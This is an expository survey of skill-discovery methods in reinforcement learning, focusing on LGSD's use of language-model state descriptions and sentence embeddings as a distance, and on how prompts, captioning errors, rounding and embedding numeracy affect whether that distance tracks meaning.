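# Distances between reinforcement-learning states built from language-model descriptions, and whether they track changes in meaning

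## States, skills and the need for a distance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error how to act. Many of its methods need a measure of how far apart two situations are. Engineers can measure this distance in centimetres, time steps or expected reward. A more recent proposal is to have a language model describe each situation in a sentence, then use the difference in meaning between two sentences as the distance between the situations. The main example is LGSD, which Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) presented in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*. To judge whether such a distance tracks meaning, we need to know which distances came before it, what their shortcomings were, and what "meaning" could mean for a robot.

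### Learning without a reward

Suppose a robot arm is mounted on a table, some distance from a cube. The state is the full situation at one time step: the arm's joint angles, the position of the gripper and the position of the cube. An action is a command to the motors. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In the ordinary setting, the environment gives the agent a reward, which is a number that scores what the agent has just done. An engineer who wants the cube on a painted mark might set the reward to 1 when it gets there and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state.

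But someone has to write and tune such a reward for each behaviour they want. A reward given only when the cube reaches the mark has a further problem, because the arm receives nothing until it pushes the cube there by luck. These problems motivate the reward-free setting, which keeps the states, actions and physics but drops the reward. The agent practises before it is given any tasks.

Skill discovery methods train a policy to produce as many different behaviours as possible. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a random vector z and feeds it to the policy, now written π(a|s,z), keeping z fixed until the episode ends. A skill is the behaviour that a given z selects. If training goes well, one z makes the arm push the cube left and another makes it push the cube away, and a second controller can later pick among these skills to solve a task. Which skills the policy learns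 depends on how "different" is defined.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

An influential early answer came from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, the paper behind the method DIAYN. Two skills count as different if an observer can tell from the visited states which one is running. The formal quantity is the mutual information between states S and skills Z,

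I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing a state and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. DIAYN keeps the distribution of skills fixed, so only the second term can improve. A neural network called the discriminator, q(z|s), learns to guess z from the current state, and the agent receives the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With sixteen equally likely skills this reward is zero when the discriminator guesses at chance, and it tops out at log 16, about 2.8, when the discriminator is certain.

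Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, and a one-legged hopper learned to hop and to balance. The problem is the objective's ceiling. Suppose one skill leaves the arm's elbow at 40.0 degrees and another leaves it at 40.5. A neural network can easily separate the two, so both skills receive the full 2.8, and the objective gives no extra reward for a larger difference or for touching the cube.

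Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference in states can make skills distinguishable without making them semantically diverse. They therefore trained each skill to act as randomly as it could while staying recognisable, which should push the skills apart. Later experiments suggest that it often does not push them far. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran DIAYN with continuous skill vectors on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and the robot learned to adopt various postures without going anywhere. The original DIAYN paper had reported ants that walk in curves, so the failure is not universal. The mathematical reason for it is that mutual information does not depend on scale, since I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible function f. Shrinking every movement of the arm a thousandfold would leave the score unchanged. Some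 researchers avoided this problem by giving the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor, which works but means that a human decides in advance which part of the state matters.

### Three distances and what they reward

If the objective has no sense of "how different", the obvious repair is to supply one. In mathematics a metric is a function d that gives each pair of points a non-negative number and obeys these rules:

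- d(x,y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same point;
- d(x,y) = d(y,x);
- d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z), the triangle inequality.

A pseudometric relaxes the first rule so that two different points may be at distance zero, though each point is still at distance zero from itself. For example, a distance that depends only on the cube's position is a pseudometric on the states of the arm and cube, because two states with the cube in the same place are at distance zero whatever the arm is doing.

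In all the methods that follow, the agent learns a function φ that maps states into a low-dimensional latent space, and it earns reward for moving through that space in the direction of z. A constraint prevents φ from placing two states further apart than a chosen distance d allows. The agent can therefore go far in the latent space only by going far according to d, so the choice of d determines which changes of state can earn a large reward. Seohong Park is first author of the papers on all three distances described next.

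LSD, the method of the 2022 paper, uses Euclidean distance between state vectors. This works well on Ant, because a robot that has walked ten metres is far from its starting state and a robot that has only lifted a leg is not. It works poorly for the arm, because Euclidean distance treats all dimensions of the state alike. Ten centimetres of gripper movement count as much as ten centimetres of cube movement, even though moving the gripper is much easier. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained LSD and DIAYN on simulated tasks of this kind. With both methods, the arm learned to move in many directions without moving the object. They also point out that the successful object-pushing in the original LSD paper relied on restricting the agent's attention to the object's state, which again means picking dimensions by hand.

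CSD rewards rare transitions. It sets the distance between a state s and its successor s′ to −log p(s′|s), up to a constant, where p is the probability of that transition under the agent's current skills. A learned model predicts the next state and the usual spread around that prediction, and the distance grows as the actual next state falls outside that spread. Waving the arm is common and soon earns little reward, while moving a cube is rare, at least at first. In a simulated kitchen, the distance was large for the sliding cabinet door at around 4,000 episodes. Once the arm could open the door, that distance fell, and the emphasis shifted to lifting the kettle and then to the microwave. With sixteen skills, CSD managed an average of 10 of the 13 kitchen tasks, against 2 for LSD, 4 for DIAYN and 0 for DADS, another method based on mutual information. Rescaling the state dimensions inside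 LSD did not produce the same effect on the object-moving tasks, so the improvement does seem to come from the adaptive distance. But rarity is only loosely related to meaning. An arm that twists into a contorted pose also makes a rare transition, and CSD favors lifting the kettle over that pose only because lifting the kettle happens to be harder.

The third distance is temporal distance, which *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) defines as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Park, Rybkin and Levine wanted a distance that works on camera images, where Euclidean distance between pixels means very little. The number of steps depends on the physics, not on how the state is represented. METRA was the first method of its type to learn varied locomotion from images on simulated four-legged and humanoid robots.

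Temporal distance can differ by direction. Pushing a cube off the table may take five steps, and getting it back may be impossible for an arm that cannot reach the floor. The distance is then five one way and infinite the other, which breaks the symmetry rule. Distances in METRA's latent space are symmetric and cannot exceed the smaller of the two values, so "cube on table" and "cube on floor" can lie at most five units apart. The METRA paper acknowledges that this is overly restrictive in highly asymmetric environments, but argues that it matters little in its benchmarks, where most movements are reversible. Losing the cube might still matter a great deal to a person.

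Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024), doubt that the move to distances was necessary. They show that METRA's training of φ approximates a standard lower bound on mutual information, partly because METRA in practice enforces its constraint on average and not for every pair of states. They argue that its reward to the policy equals a mutual-information term plus a term that encourages exploration. Their own method, built on mutual information with that exploration term, performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. This is a serious objection to the claim that mutual information can't be made to work. It doesn't show that the original objective was adequate, since that lacked the exploration term, nor is it evidence that steps measure meaning. Park, Oh and colleagues, in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026), still treated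 METRA and Zheng and Tuyls's method as the state of the art to beat. They also found that under METRA the same z can select quite different behaviour as training goes on, so the link between a vector and its skill is less settled than the notation suggests.

### Why the waving arm led to language

The standard complaint in this literature is that the arm learns to wave without ever touching the cube. Rho and colleagues placed the cube as far from the arm as their set-up allowed and trained five earlier methods on it. DIAYN and DADS could not move the cube, but LSD, CSD and METRA could. LSD uses Euclidean distance and had ignored the object in the CSD experiments. The simulators and tasks differ, so the two findings need not conflict, but they do show that methods using Euclidean distance tend to ignore objects without always doing so.

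The deeper objection still holds, because none of the three distances measures what a change means. A person watching the arm would say that nothing much happened until the cube moved, even if the waving covered a lot of space, looked unusual or took a long time. Rho and colleagues therefore call state coverage and distinguishability mere proxies for semantic diversity. They propose using language to measure the difference instead, based on the empirical claim that large language models judge the significance of behaviour in a way closer to human judgement.

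A text embedding model is trained to assign each text a vector with a fixed number of components, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity. For u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), the similarity is about 0.71 and the distance about 0.29, and doubling the length of either vector changes neither value. (*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists the similarity itself under the name "cosine distance".) The language distance between two states, d_lang, is the cosine distance between the embeddings of their descriptions.

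### Three senses of "semantic change"

Saying that a distance should follow meaning leaves open whose meaning, and for what purpose. At least three things could be intended.

In the weakest sense, a change in meaning is just a change in the description. If the language model writes "the cube is near the gripper" for one state and "the cube is at the edge of the table" for another, the states differ in this sense. A language distance tracks such changes almost by construction, so success here proves little. Whether the description changes also depends on what the model is told to mention. A model told to report only the cube's position will write the same sentence for a folded arm and an outstretched one if the cube is in the same place.

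A more demanding sense is that the prospects for reward change. Suppose the arm holds the cube, and its grip slips by a few millimetres. The description may well stay the same while the chance of reaching the mark drops. Reinforcement learning has a well-developed tool for this sense, the bisimulation distance, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) developed in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In the form that Tao, Xu and You (2025) use in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, it reads

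d(s,s′) = max over a of { |R(s,a) − R(s′,a)| + γ W₁(P(·|s,a), P(·|s′,a); d) }.

Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(·|s,a) is the probability distribution over next states. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance d between the states it moves between. The definition is circular because W₁ depends on d, but the values converge if d starts at 0 everywhere and the formula is applied repeatedly. Two states are close if every action gives about the same reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close.

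A small example, modelled on a four-state one in Ferns and colleagues, shows the arithmetic. There is one action, "carry on", and γ is 0.9. In state v the cube is on the mark, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the round. In state u the round is over and the reward is always 0. In state s the grip is firm, and the arm reaches v with probability 0.8; otherwise it drops the cube and the next state is u. In state t the grip is a little looser and the probability of reaching v is 0.7. Neither s nor t gives an immediate reward. The distance between u and v is 1, the difference in their rewards. Turning the next-state distribution of s into that of t means moving 0.1 of the probability from v to u, so W₁ is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and d(s,t) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The values of s and t are 0.72 and 0.63, which also differ by 0.09.

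The match is expected, though not always exact, because the difference between the optimal values of two states can never exceed their bisimulation distance. States with equal values can still be far apart, however. Suppose the cube is just left of the mark in one state and just right of it in another. A push the correct way earns a reward of 1 and ends the round, while a push the wrong way ends it with no reward. Both states have value 1, but their distance is also 1, because the formula compares the same push in both states and takes the largest difference. A variant that compares only what a given policy does can make the opposite error and treat different states as identical. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, construct two states in which the policy chooses different actions with different rewards,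 but the average reward is the same and the distance is zero.

A more basic limit for skill discovery is that the bisimulation distance can't distinguish states in a reward-free setting. If the reward in v is set to zero, all four states in the example are at distance zero from one another. Echchahed and Castro describe a variant that replaces the reward term with one about which features the agent can control, but that variant no longer concerns prospects for reward. The standard version is useful once a task is specified, because one can then check whether states that a language distance places far apart also differ in the reward the agent can expect.

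In the remaining sense, two states differ semantically when people judge them to differ. Most readers will understand "semantic" this way, but this sense can disagree with both of the others. A cube that has rolled across a blank table may look unchanged to an onlooker even if the description contains new coordinates, and someone may be alarmed by a robot arm about to knock over a glass even if no reward depends on the glass. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) starts from this sense. It notes that methods guided by demonstrations, videos or language-model prompts often produce skills that are acceptable but semantically alike, such as many ways of running forward. Its own method collects semantic labels from people, trains a predictor on them, and uses that predictor in a reward for semantically meaningful skills.

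## How a language model describes a state

Whichever sense of "semantic" is used, a language distance can reflect only changes that appear in the description. It therefore depends heavily on how the description is produced, and in LGSD a person decides most of that in advance.

### From numbers to a sentence

In LGSD's experiments a state is a list of numbers, 16 of them for the arm and cube and 39 for the Ant robot. Rho and colleagues begin with a fixed rule, the state annotator g, which writes numbers out as text, for example "Object's x, y, z coordinates: [0, 1.0, 0.2]". To this they add a prompt in which the user tells the language model what to report. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in its April 2024 version, may write any introduction it likes, but it has to finish with a sentence after the keyword "Description:". The training program keeps that sentence and throws the rest away. In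 symbols,

description(s) = LLM(prompt, g(s)).

Language models normally pick each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Rho and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always picks the most probable word. They then treat the model as a function that assigns one description to each state.

Querying such a model at every step would be far too slow. For the arm, the learning algorithm processes transitions in batches of 16,384, and each transition involves two states. Rho and colleagues therefore discretise the states, grouping nearby values into cells, and cache the answers. The program stores each query with its description and reuses that description when the query recurs. How much this saves depends on the size of the cells, which the paper does not report. With 20 cells per coordinate, the six coordinates in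 the arm's prompt would allow 20⁶, or 64 million, different queries, though an agent would visit only a small part of them. The cache also makes the labels repeatable, because the same query always returns the stored description.

### What the prompts let through

The paper prints three prompts. Two of them confine the agent to the north, and the third lets the arm push the cube in any direction. Each sets out conditions and a sentence for each condition:

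| Prompt | Condition | What the final sentence contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, north only | robot's y-coordinate below 0 | the fact that the robot is in the southern area |
| Ant, north only | robot's y-coordinate 0 or more | the robot's x and y position |
| Arm, any direction | cube at the origin | the distance from gripper to cube |
| Arm, any direction | cube anywhere else | the cube's x and y position |
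| Arm, north only | cube at the origin | the distance from gripper to cube |
| Arm, north only | cube's y-coordinate below 0 | the fact that the cube is in the southern area |
| Arm, north only | cube's y-coordinate 0 or more | the cube's x and y position |

In the printed example for Ant, the robot stands at x = 6.5, y = −0.5. GPT-4 Turbo compares −0.5 with 0 and describes the robot as being in the southern area. It would write the same sentence for a robot fifty metres further south. North of y = 0, the sentence includes the coordinates, so it changes as the robot walks. The language distance between any two southern positions is therefore zero, while northern positions remain distinct. An agent rewarded for covering language distance gets no reward for moving around within the south, and the skills that Ant learned under this prompt mostly stayed in the north.

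The prompt for the arm asks for a different description depending on whether the cube has moved. The cube starts at the origin, and until it moves, the sentence gives only its distance from the gripper. The description therefore changes when the arm reaches towards the cube, but not when it swings in an arc around it. Once the cube has moved, the sentence gives the cube's position and omits the gripper. With this prompt, LGSD no longer counts waving the arm as a difference, except where it changes the gripper's distance from the cube.

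The same filter removes things a person might care about. None of the arm's sentences mentions the cube's orientation or height, so turning the cube over doesn't change the description. If the arm has pushed the cube to one side and then learns to lift it straight up, the description also stays the same, though most onlookers would find the lift more impressive than another push. A prompt sorts the states into classes that share a description, and any distance computed from descriptions is zero within a class, however good the embedding model is.

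Some information is lost before the text reaches the language model. Rho and colleagues define the annotator as a translation of the state vector "without any addition or loss of information". But in the printed prompts, the text for the arm contains only the positions of the gripper and the cube, 6 of the 16 numbers. The text for Ant contains only position and rotation, 6 of the 39 numbers, and leaves out the joint angles and all the velocities. Two Ant states that differ only in joint angles therefore get the same description, although the policy still receives the full state vector and can use those angles to make the robot walk.

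Choosing what to mention is similar to what earlier researchers did when they gave the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor. Rho and colleagues see an advantage in using a prompt because, unlike a fixed subset of the state, it can change focus partway through, from the gripper's distance to the cube's position. This difference is real, but it may not require a language model.

### What the language model adds

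Read closely, the prompts are short programs in English. A programmer could replace the arm's general prompt with this:

```
if the cube is not at the origin:
    write "The cube's x, y position is {x}, {y}."
else:
    write "The distance is {d} units."
```

The replacement would take almost no compute, make no arithmetic errors and word every sentence the same way. Rho and colleagues did not try it. They compared LGSD with five methods that use no language, so their results cannot separate the language model's contribution from that of the rules. The prompts also hardly test whether the model judges significance as people do, because a person has already decided in each prompt what is significant.

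The printed outputs contain one point in the model's favour. In the arm's northward prompt, two rules apply when the cube is at the origin. The rule for a y-coordinate of "0 or more" calls for the cube's position, and the rule for coordinates that match the origin's calls for the distance to the gripper. A program that used the first matching rule in the order listed would report the position "0, 0" for as long as the cube stood still, so the description would never show the arm approaching. GPT-4 Turbo gives the distance, as the prompt's writer evidently intended. However, a programmer could fix the problem by swapping two lines, and one example doesn't guarantee that the model resolves the conflict the same way in every cell.

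A more promising demonstration appears at the start of the paper, where LGSD learned skills that move only the edible objects among four on a table, a banana and a can of meat. Coordinates don't show which objects are edible, but a language model can supply that information. The paper does not print the prompt for this demonstration, so it is unclear whether the model identified the edible objects or the prompt named them. Even if the model identified them, a single query would have been enough, because whether an object is edible does not change between time steps. For this reason, some methods have a language model write a state-scoring program once, before training begins.

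Researchers were already labelling states by fixed rule. The captioners in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) fill in a template from the simulator's variables. For Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the template lists the kinds of object in view, the player's possessions and any health problems. It does not count the objects, so one tree and ten trees produce the same text. It also adds the same word, "hungry", whenever the hunger score is below 9, however hungry the player is. Templates therefore also leave out information, but readers can tell exactly what is missing from the template's rules.

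A template can also supply the context that a bare number lacks. *PARL* (2025) uses language models as game-playing agents and has a Python script for each game that turns the raw state into a sentence. In Frozen Lake, the raw state "6" becomes row 1, column 2 of a 4×4 grid. In Taxi, the same "6" becomes a taxi in the top left corner, a passenger at the green stop and a destination at the yellow one. A text embedding of "6" alone can't reflect either meaning, but embeddings of the sentences can. A template can therefore provide much of the benefit of putting states into words without a language model to write the descriptions.

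### Labels from images and labels with structure

Templates need access to the simulator's variables, which a robot with only a camera does not have. Rahman and Xue (2024), in *Natural Language-based State Representation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead caption the current image with LLaVA, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text). They then instruct a second model, LLaMA, to rewrite the caption without details that do not matter for the task, such as colours. A sentence-embedding model turns the result into a vector, which the agent uses as its observation.

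Rahman and Xue tested this on Frozen Lake, where a figure has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Agents trained on raw images and agents trained on descriptions both mastered the task. When the ice changed colour or texture, the agents trained on descriptions maintained their performance and those trained on images failed. The result shows that the filter can be useful, and here the models do translate a picture into words. But it worked because Rahman and Xue knew that colour was irrelevant. If the agent had to pick up a red key and not a blue one, the same instruction would remove the colour it needs to tell them apart.

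Another weakness of free-flowing captions is that a change in the state may alter only a small part of the text. Suppose a sixty-word description of a kitchen uses four words to say whether the mug is on the table or in the cupboard. Moving the mug changes only those four words, so the two descriptions remain very similar overall. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this score dilution in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*. Splitting the text by object helps, but "blue mug on the table" still mixes colour with location in a single phrase, so the unchanged colour masks part of the change in location, a problem they call attribute entanglement.

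Their method, StateFactory, has a language model break each observation down into objects, and each object into an identity and a set of attributes with values. The mug becomes an object with the identity "mug", the colour "blue" and the location "on the table". When someone moves it, only the location value changes. Shen and colleagues checked the labels by using them to predict progress on tasks in text-based environments. On an error scale from 0 to 1, raw observations scored 0.57, a plain textual summary of the state 0.43, a summary split by object 0.35 and the full breakdown into attributes 0.30. Letting the labelling model reason before it answered also reduced the error, from 0.55 to 0.41 with one model. LGSD's "Description:" keyword allows something similar, and in one printed output GPT-4 Turbo writes out the whole distance formula before describing the state in a sentence.

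StateFactory computes the label at time t from the current observation, the last action, the previous label and the goal. Two visits to the same state by different routes can therefore produce different labels, so the label is not a function of the state alone. This helps in following progress within one task, because the label can keep a record of where the mug was last seen, but it also means that a distance based on these labels may be nonzero between a state and itself. Skill discovery also has no goal to supply, so it would need a version of the method without that input.

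The format of a description affects which changes look large, even when the content is fixed. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for decision-making agents, generates several versions of every state from one underlying grid. In one example, the agent faces north, and the sentence version places a gold key ahead of it and four other items, including the goal, to its right. If the agent turned east without moving, the sentence version would have to give all five items a new direction. In the character-map version, the same turn replaces one arrow with another. Both versions are correct, but a distance computed from the sentences would make turning on the spot look like a large change.

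*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) compared four ways of presenting a grid world to a language model: sentences with coordinates, a character map, a list of objects with their properties, and directions relative to the agent. The model, the open-weight Llama 3 70B, read the state and suggested the agent's next action. Jain and Grossmann found the character map the most consistent and reliable format, though they give no scores for the individual formats. *Visual Planning* (2025) suggests that this preference does not generalise far. It trained models to describe a grid before solving it, using either coordinates or a character map, and neither format consistently improved on models that went straight to the solution. Training on a task may accustom a model to whatever format it sees, whereas Jain and Grossmann prompted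 their model without such training. Both studies measured how well a model acts on a description, and a format that is good for choosing actions could still be a poor basis for distances.

### Errors in the labels

Descriptions cause the most trouble for a distance when their wording changes but the world does not. Galliena, Rosa and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning*. An agent moved through simulated homes and captioned the same objects from different viewpoints. One model called a single piece of furniture a "sofa", a "couch" and an "armchair". Across five off-the-shelf models, captions of the same object had an average cosine similarity of 53 to 60 per cent, which is a cosine distance of 0.40 to 0.47, even though the object had not moved or changed.

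Galliena and colleagues reduced the problem by training a model that keeps a memory of each object, with its position and all its earlier captions. Average similarity rose to 89 per cent, and fell back to 52 per cent when they removed the memory. Part of the improvement comes from their training captions, which leave out anything that depends on the viewpoint, including relative position. Such captions are sensible for naming furniture but would be useless for the arm, because its task depends on the cube's position.

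LGSD avoids most of this trouble because its model reads exact coordinates and has a template to follow, but the model does not always follow it. The arm's general prompt asks for a sentence that begins "The cube's x, y position is", while the printed output begins "The object's x, y position is" and puts the coordinates in square brackets. The printed output for the northward prompt gives the same coordinates for the cube without brackets. A temperature of 0 does not prevent such variation, because each cell produces a different query and the model can word each answer differently. If it wrote "cube" in one cell and "object" in the next, the agent could cover some language distance just by crossing the border. Rho and colleagues do not report how often their model departed from the template.

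Language models also get facts wrong. *Selective Perception* (Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues, 2023) used a language model with three billion parameters to summarise states of the dungeon game NetHack, keeping only what mattered for the current task. When the task was to pick up and eat a nearby apple, the model wrote "You have an apple." Such an error is particularly damaging to a distance because it gives the state before the apple is picked up the description that belongs to the state afterwards, so the distance between them is zero even though the task requires that step. The paper reports that false or distracting details appeared regularly, but does not give a rate.

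BLINDER cannot invent facts about a state because it builds the description from a full list of true statements, between 30 and 40 of them in NetHack. It adds statements one at a time for as long as a learned function predicts an improvement. On average it left out 83 per cent of the statements, though some of those it kept were still trivial, such as the character's constitution score. To learn which statements to include, BLINDER needs tasks and expert demonstrations of them, and an agent that practises before it is given any tasks has neither.

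Jain and Grossmann checked 30 of their model's outputs by hand and judged that it had interpreted the state correctly in 76 per cent of them. With so few outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. Their model, Llama 3, dates from 2024, so current models should do better. Reading a map of characters is also harder than checking whether one number is below zero, which is most of what LGSD requires. The error rate for LGSD's prompts is probably much lower, but nobody has published it.

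Rounding causes a different kind of error, which better language models won't remove. Suppose the cells are 5 centimetres wide. A cube that slides from 11 to 14 centimetres stays in its cell and keeps its description, while a cube that moves from 14.9 to 15.1 gets a new one. At 10 centimetres per second and 60 simulation steps per second, a cube moves less than 2 millimetres per step, so its description would change about once every thirty steps, and the distance between consecutive descriptions would be zero the rest of the time. Rounding also determines when the cube counts as having moved. After a slight nudge, its rounded coordinates are still at the origin, so the sentence still gives the distance to the gripper.

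Smaller cells would make these jumps smaller but require more queries, which are expensive. Echchahed and Castro list computing cost first among the difficulties of using language models to represent states. Jain and Grossmann, whose agent received a suggestion every five or ten steps, found the cost prohibitive for large training runs. Their longest runs lasted 5 million steps, or a million queries at one every five steps. They suggest training smaller models to provide the suggestions instead. The cache in LGSD reduces the number of queries, but it gives every state in a cell the same description.

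## How two descriptions become a distance

Once the language model has written a sentence for each of two states, LGSD uses a sentence-embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector. A short formula then compares the two vectors to give the distance between the states. The meaning of that distance depends mostly on which sentences the embedding model learned to treat as similar.

### How an embedding model learns what is close

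A sentence-embedding model usually begins as an ordinary language model. It splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it. It then combines these into one sentence vector, often by averaging them. Without further training, sentence vectors are a poor basis for distances. They tend to cluster in a few directions, as Parupudi explains in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), so even unrelated sentences can have a high cosine similarity.

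Developers correct this with contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that ought to count as similar, such as two phrasings of the same question, and feed the model a batch of such pairs at a time. Training then adjusts the model so that each text lies closer to its partner than to the other texts in the batch. For a text with embedding e and a partner with embedding e⁺, a common loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

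L = −log [ exp(cos(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(e, eⱼ)/τ) ].

The sum runs over the partner and the other candidate texts, and τ is a small constant that controls how heavily near misses count. Suppose τ = 0.1, the partner has similarity 0.8, and two other texts have similarities 0.5 and 0.1. The fraction is then about 0.95 and the loss about 0.05, so training has little to correct. If the similarity of 0.5 were 0.8 instead, the loss would be about 0.69, and training would lower that similarity.

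The distinctions a model learns therefore depend on which texts share a batch. If the other texts are about recipes and football, the model can do well by topic alone, without learning to separate "the cube is at 0.3" from "the cube is at 0.9". According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), the kind of similarity a model learns depends entirely on its training. Rho and colleagues cite Sentence-Transformer, a widely used family of embedding models, but do not say which model they used. Readers therefore don't know what data it was trained on or what kind of similarity LGSD's distances reflect.

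### The formula and an example

Let e and e′ be the embeddings of the descriptions of states s and s′. The language distance is

d_lang(s, s′) = 1 − cos(e, e′).

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of components, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The vectors below are invented and come from no model:

- A = (0.8, 0.6, 0), for "The cube's x, y position is 0.3, 0.2."
- B = (0.6, 0.8, 0), for "The cube's x, y position is 0.4, 0.2."
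- C = (0, 0.6, 0.8), for "The distance is 0.5 units."

Each has length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product. For A and B it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which gives d(A,B) = 0.04. For B and C it is 0.48, so d(B,C) = 0.52, and for A and C it is 0.36, so d(A,C) = 0.64. (The route from A to C through B adds up to only 0.56, so cosine distance breaks the triangle inequality.)

In this example, switching sentence templates adds far more distance than moving the cube ten centimetres. The numbers were chosen to give that result, but there is reason to expect something similar from a real model, because A and B share almost all their words and C shares few of them. In LGSD the template switches when the cube first leaves the origin. If the switch produces a large distance, it could encourage the arm to make that first nudge, as much because of the phrasing as because of the cube.

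For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance between their tips (Bouhsine, 2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*). Squaring shrinks small differences relative to large ones. The angle between B and C (about 61 degrees) is roughly four times the angle between A and B (about 16 degrees), but the cosine distance is thirteen times as large. A slight change in a description therefore produces a very small d_lang.

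The scale also varies between embedding models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared ten of them on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs that people considered almost unrelated, most models gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, while models of the E5 family gave 0.6 to 1. Pairs with higher human ratings still tended to get higher scores, and that ordering is all a search engine needs. LGSD, however, uses the raw value as a limit on how far apart two states may lie in its latent space, so replacing the embedding model could change that limit severalfold.

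### Descriptions that differ only in numbers

Most of LGSD's descriptions follow a template and differ only in their coordinates. The distance can reflect the cube's movement across the table only if the embedding model is sensitive to numbers inside a sentence. Deng, Duan and colleagues tested embedding models for this sensitivity in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), using a dataset called EmbedNum-1K.

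Deng and colleagues began with 545 finance questions, each containing one number and a comparison, and had a language model write a counterpart to each with the comparison reversed. From these they drew 1,000 questions, half asking for values above a threshold and half for values below it. Each question came with two answers that differ only in the number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", one answer gives a stock a ratio of 220 and the other a ratio of 180. An embedding model passes if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question, and guessing would succeed half the time. They then rewrote the numbers to produce 18 versions of the dataset, including integers of different lengths, decimals, percentages and numbers with commas.

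Across 13 models and all formats, the mean accuracy was 0.54. Models built on large language models averaged 0.56 and smaller encoders 0.51. The formats closest to LGSD's coordinates gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Integers, 1–999 | One decimal place (8.3) | Two decimal places (8.67) | Tenths (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MPNet | 51.5 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
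| text-embedding-3-small | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53.7 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 69.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 52.1 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 74.2 |
| Mean of all 13 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 61.6 |

With 1,000 questions, guessing would usually score between 47 and 53 per cent, so none of the scores in the MiniLM and MPNet rows can be distinguished from chance. These are small encoders that Sentence-Transformers users commonly choose. The larger models do much better on tenths, which helps with descriptions of a cube on a table, whose coordinates in metres look like 0.3 or 0.2. It helps less with a description such as "the distance is 6.53 units", which appears in one of LGSD's printed outputs.

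Deng and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of significant figures rose. Models often split long numbers into several tokens, so that "1,100" becomes "1", a comma and "100", and this may obscure the number's size. But spelling numbers out in words helped most models only a little, and a model with extra training on financial text did no better than the model it came from. The models were generally more accurate when the context was removed and the question was simply which number is above 200. Deng and colleagues also put every integer from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder. The similarity between sentences with neighbouring numbers was close to 1, and noticeably higher than the similarity between the bare numbers.

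EmbedNum-1K tests whether embeddings reflect that a number satisfies a threshold, so it does not show whether LGSD's distance ignores coordinates. LGSD needs 0.3 to lie nearer to 0.4 than to 0.9. An embedding model whose distances matched numerical closeness perfectly would place 220 and 180 equally near to 200, so it would do no better than chance at separating numbers above 200 from those below. A score near 50 per cent is therefore compatible with distances that track numerical closeness well or not at all. The experiment with neighbouring integers does not settle the matter either, because sentences containing 200 and 201 ought to be very close, and LGSD needs to place 200 and 900 further apart. The experiment does show that the number can contribute very little to the distance compared with the rest of the sentence.

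Earlier work suggests that an embedding may encode a number's size even when cosine similarity makes poor use of that information. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained small networks (probes) to recover a number's value from its embedding. The probes worked well on unseen numbers within the training range but failed outside it. For integers below 100, even a linear probe was competitive. The embeddings were of single numbers, not sentences, and came from models that are now old. The difference between a probe and cosine similarity still matters, because a probe learns which directions in the vector encode size and ignores the others, while cosine similarity uses all of them without reweighting.

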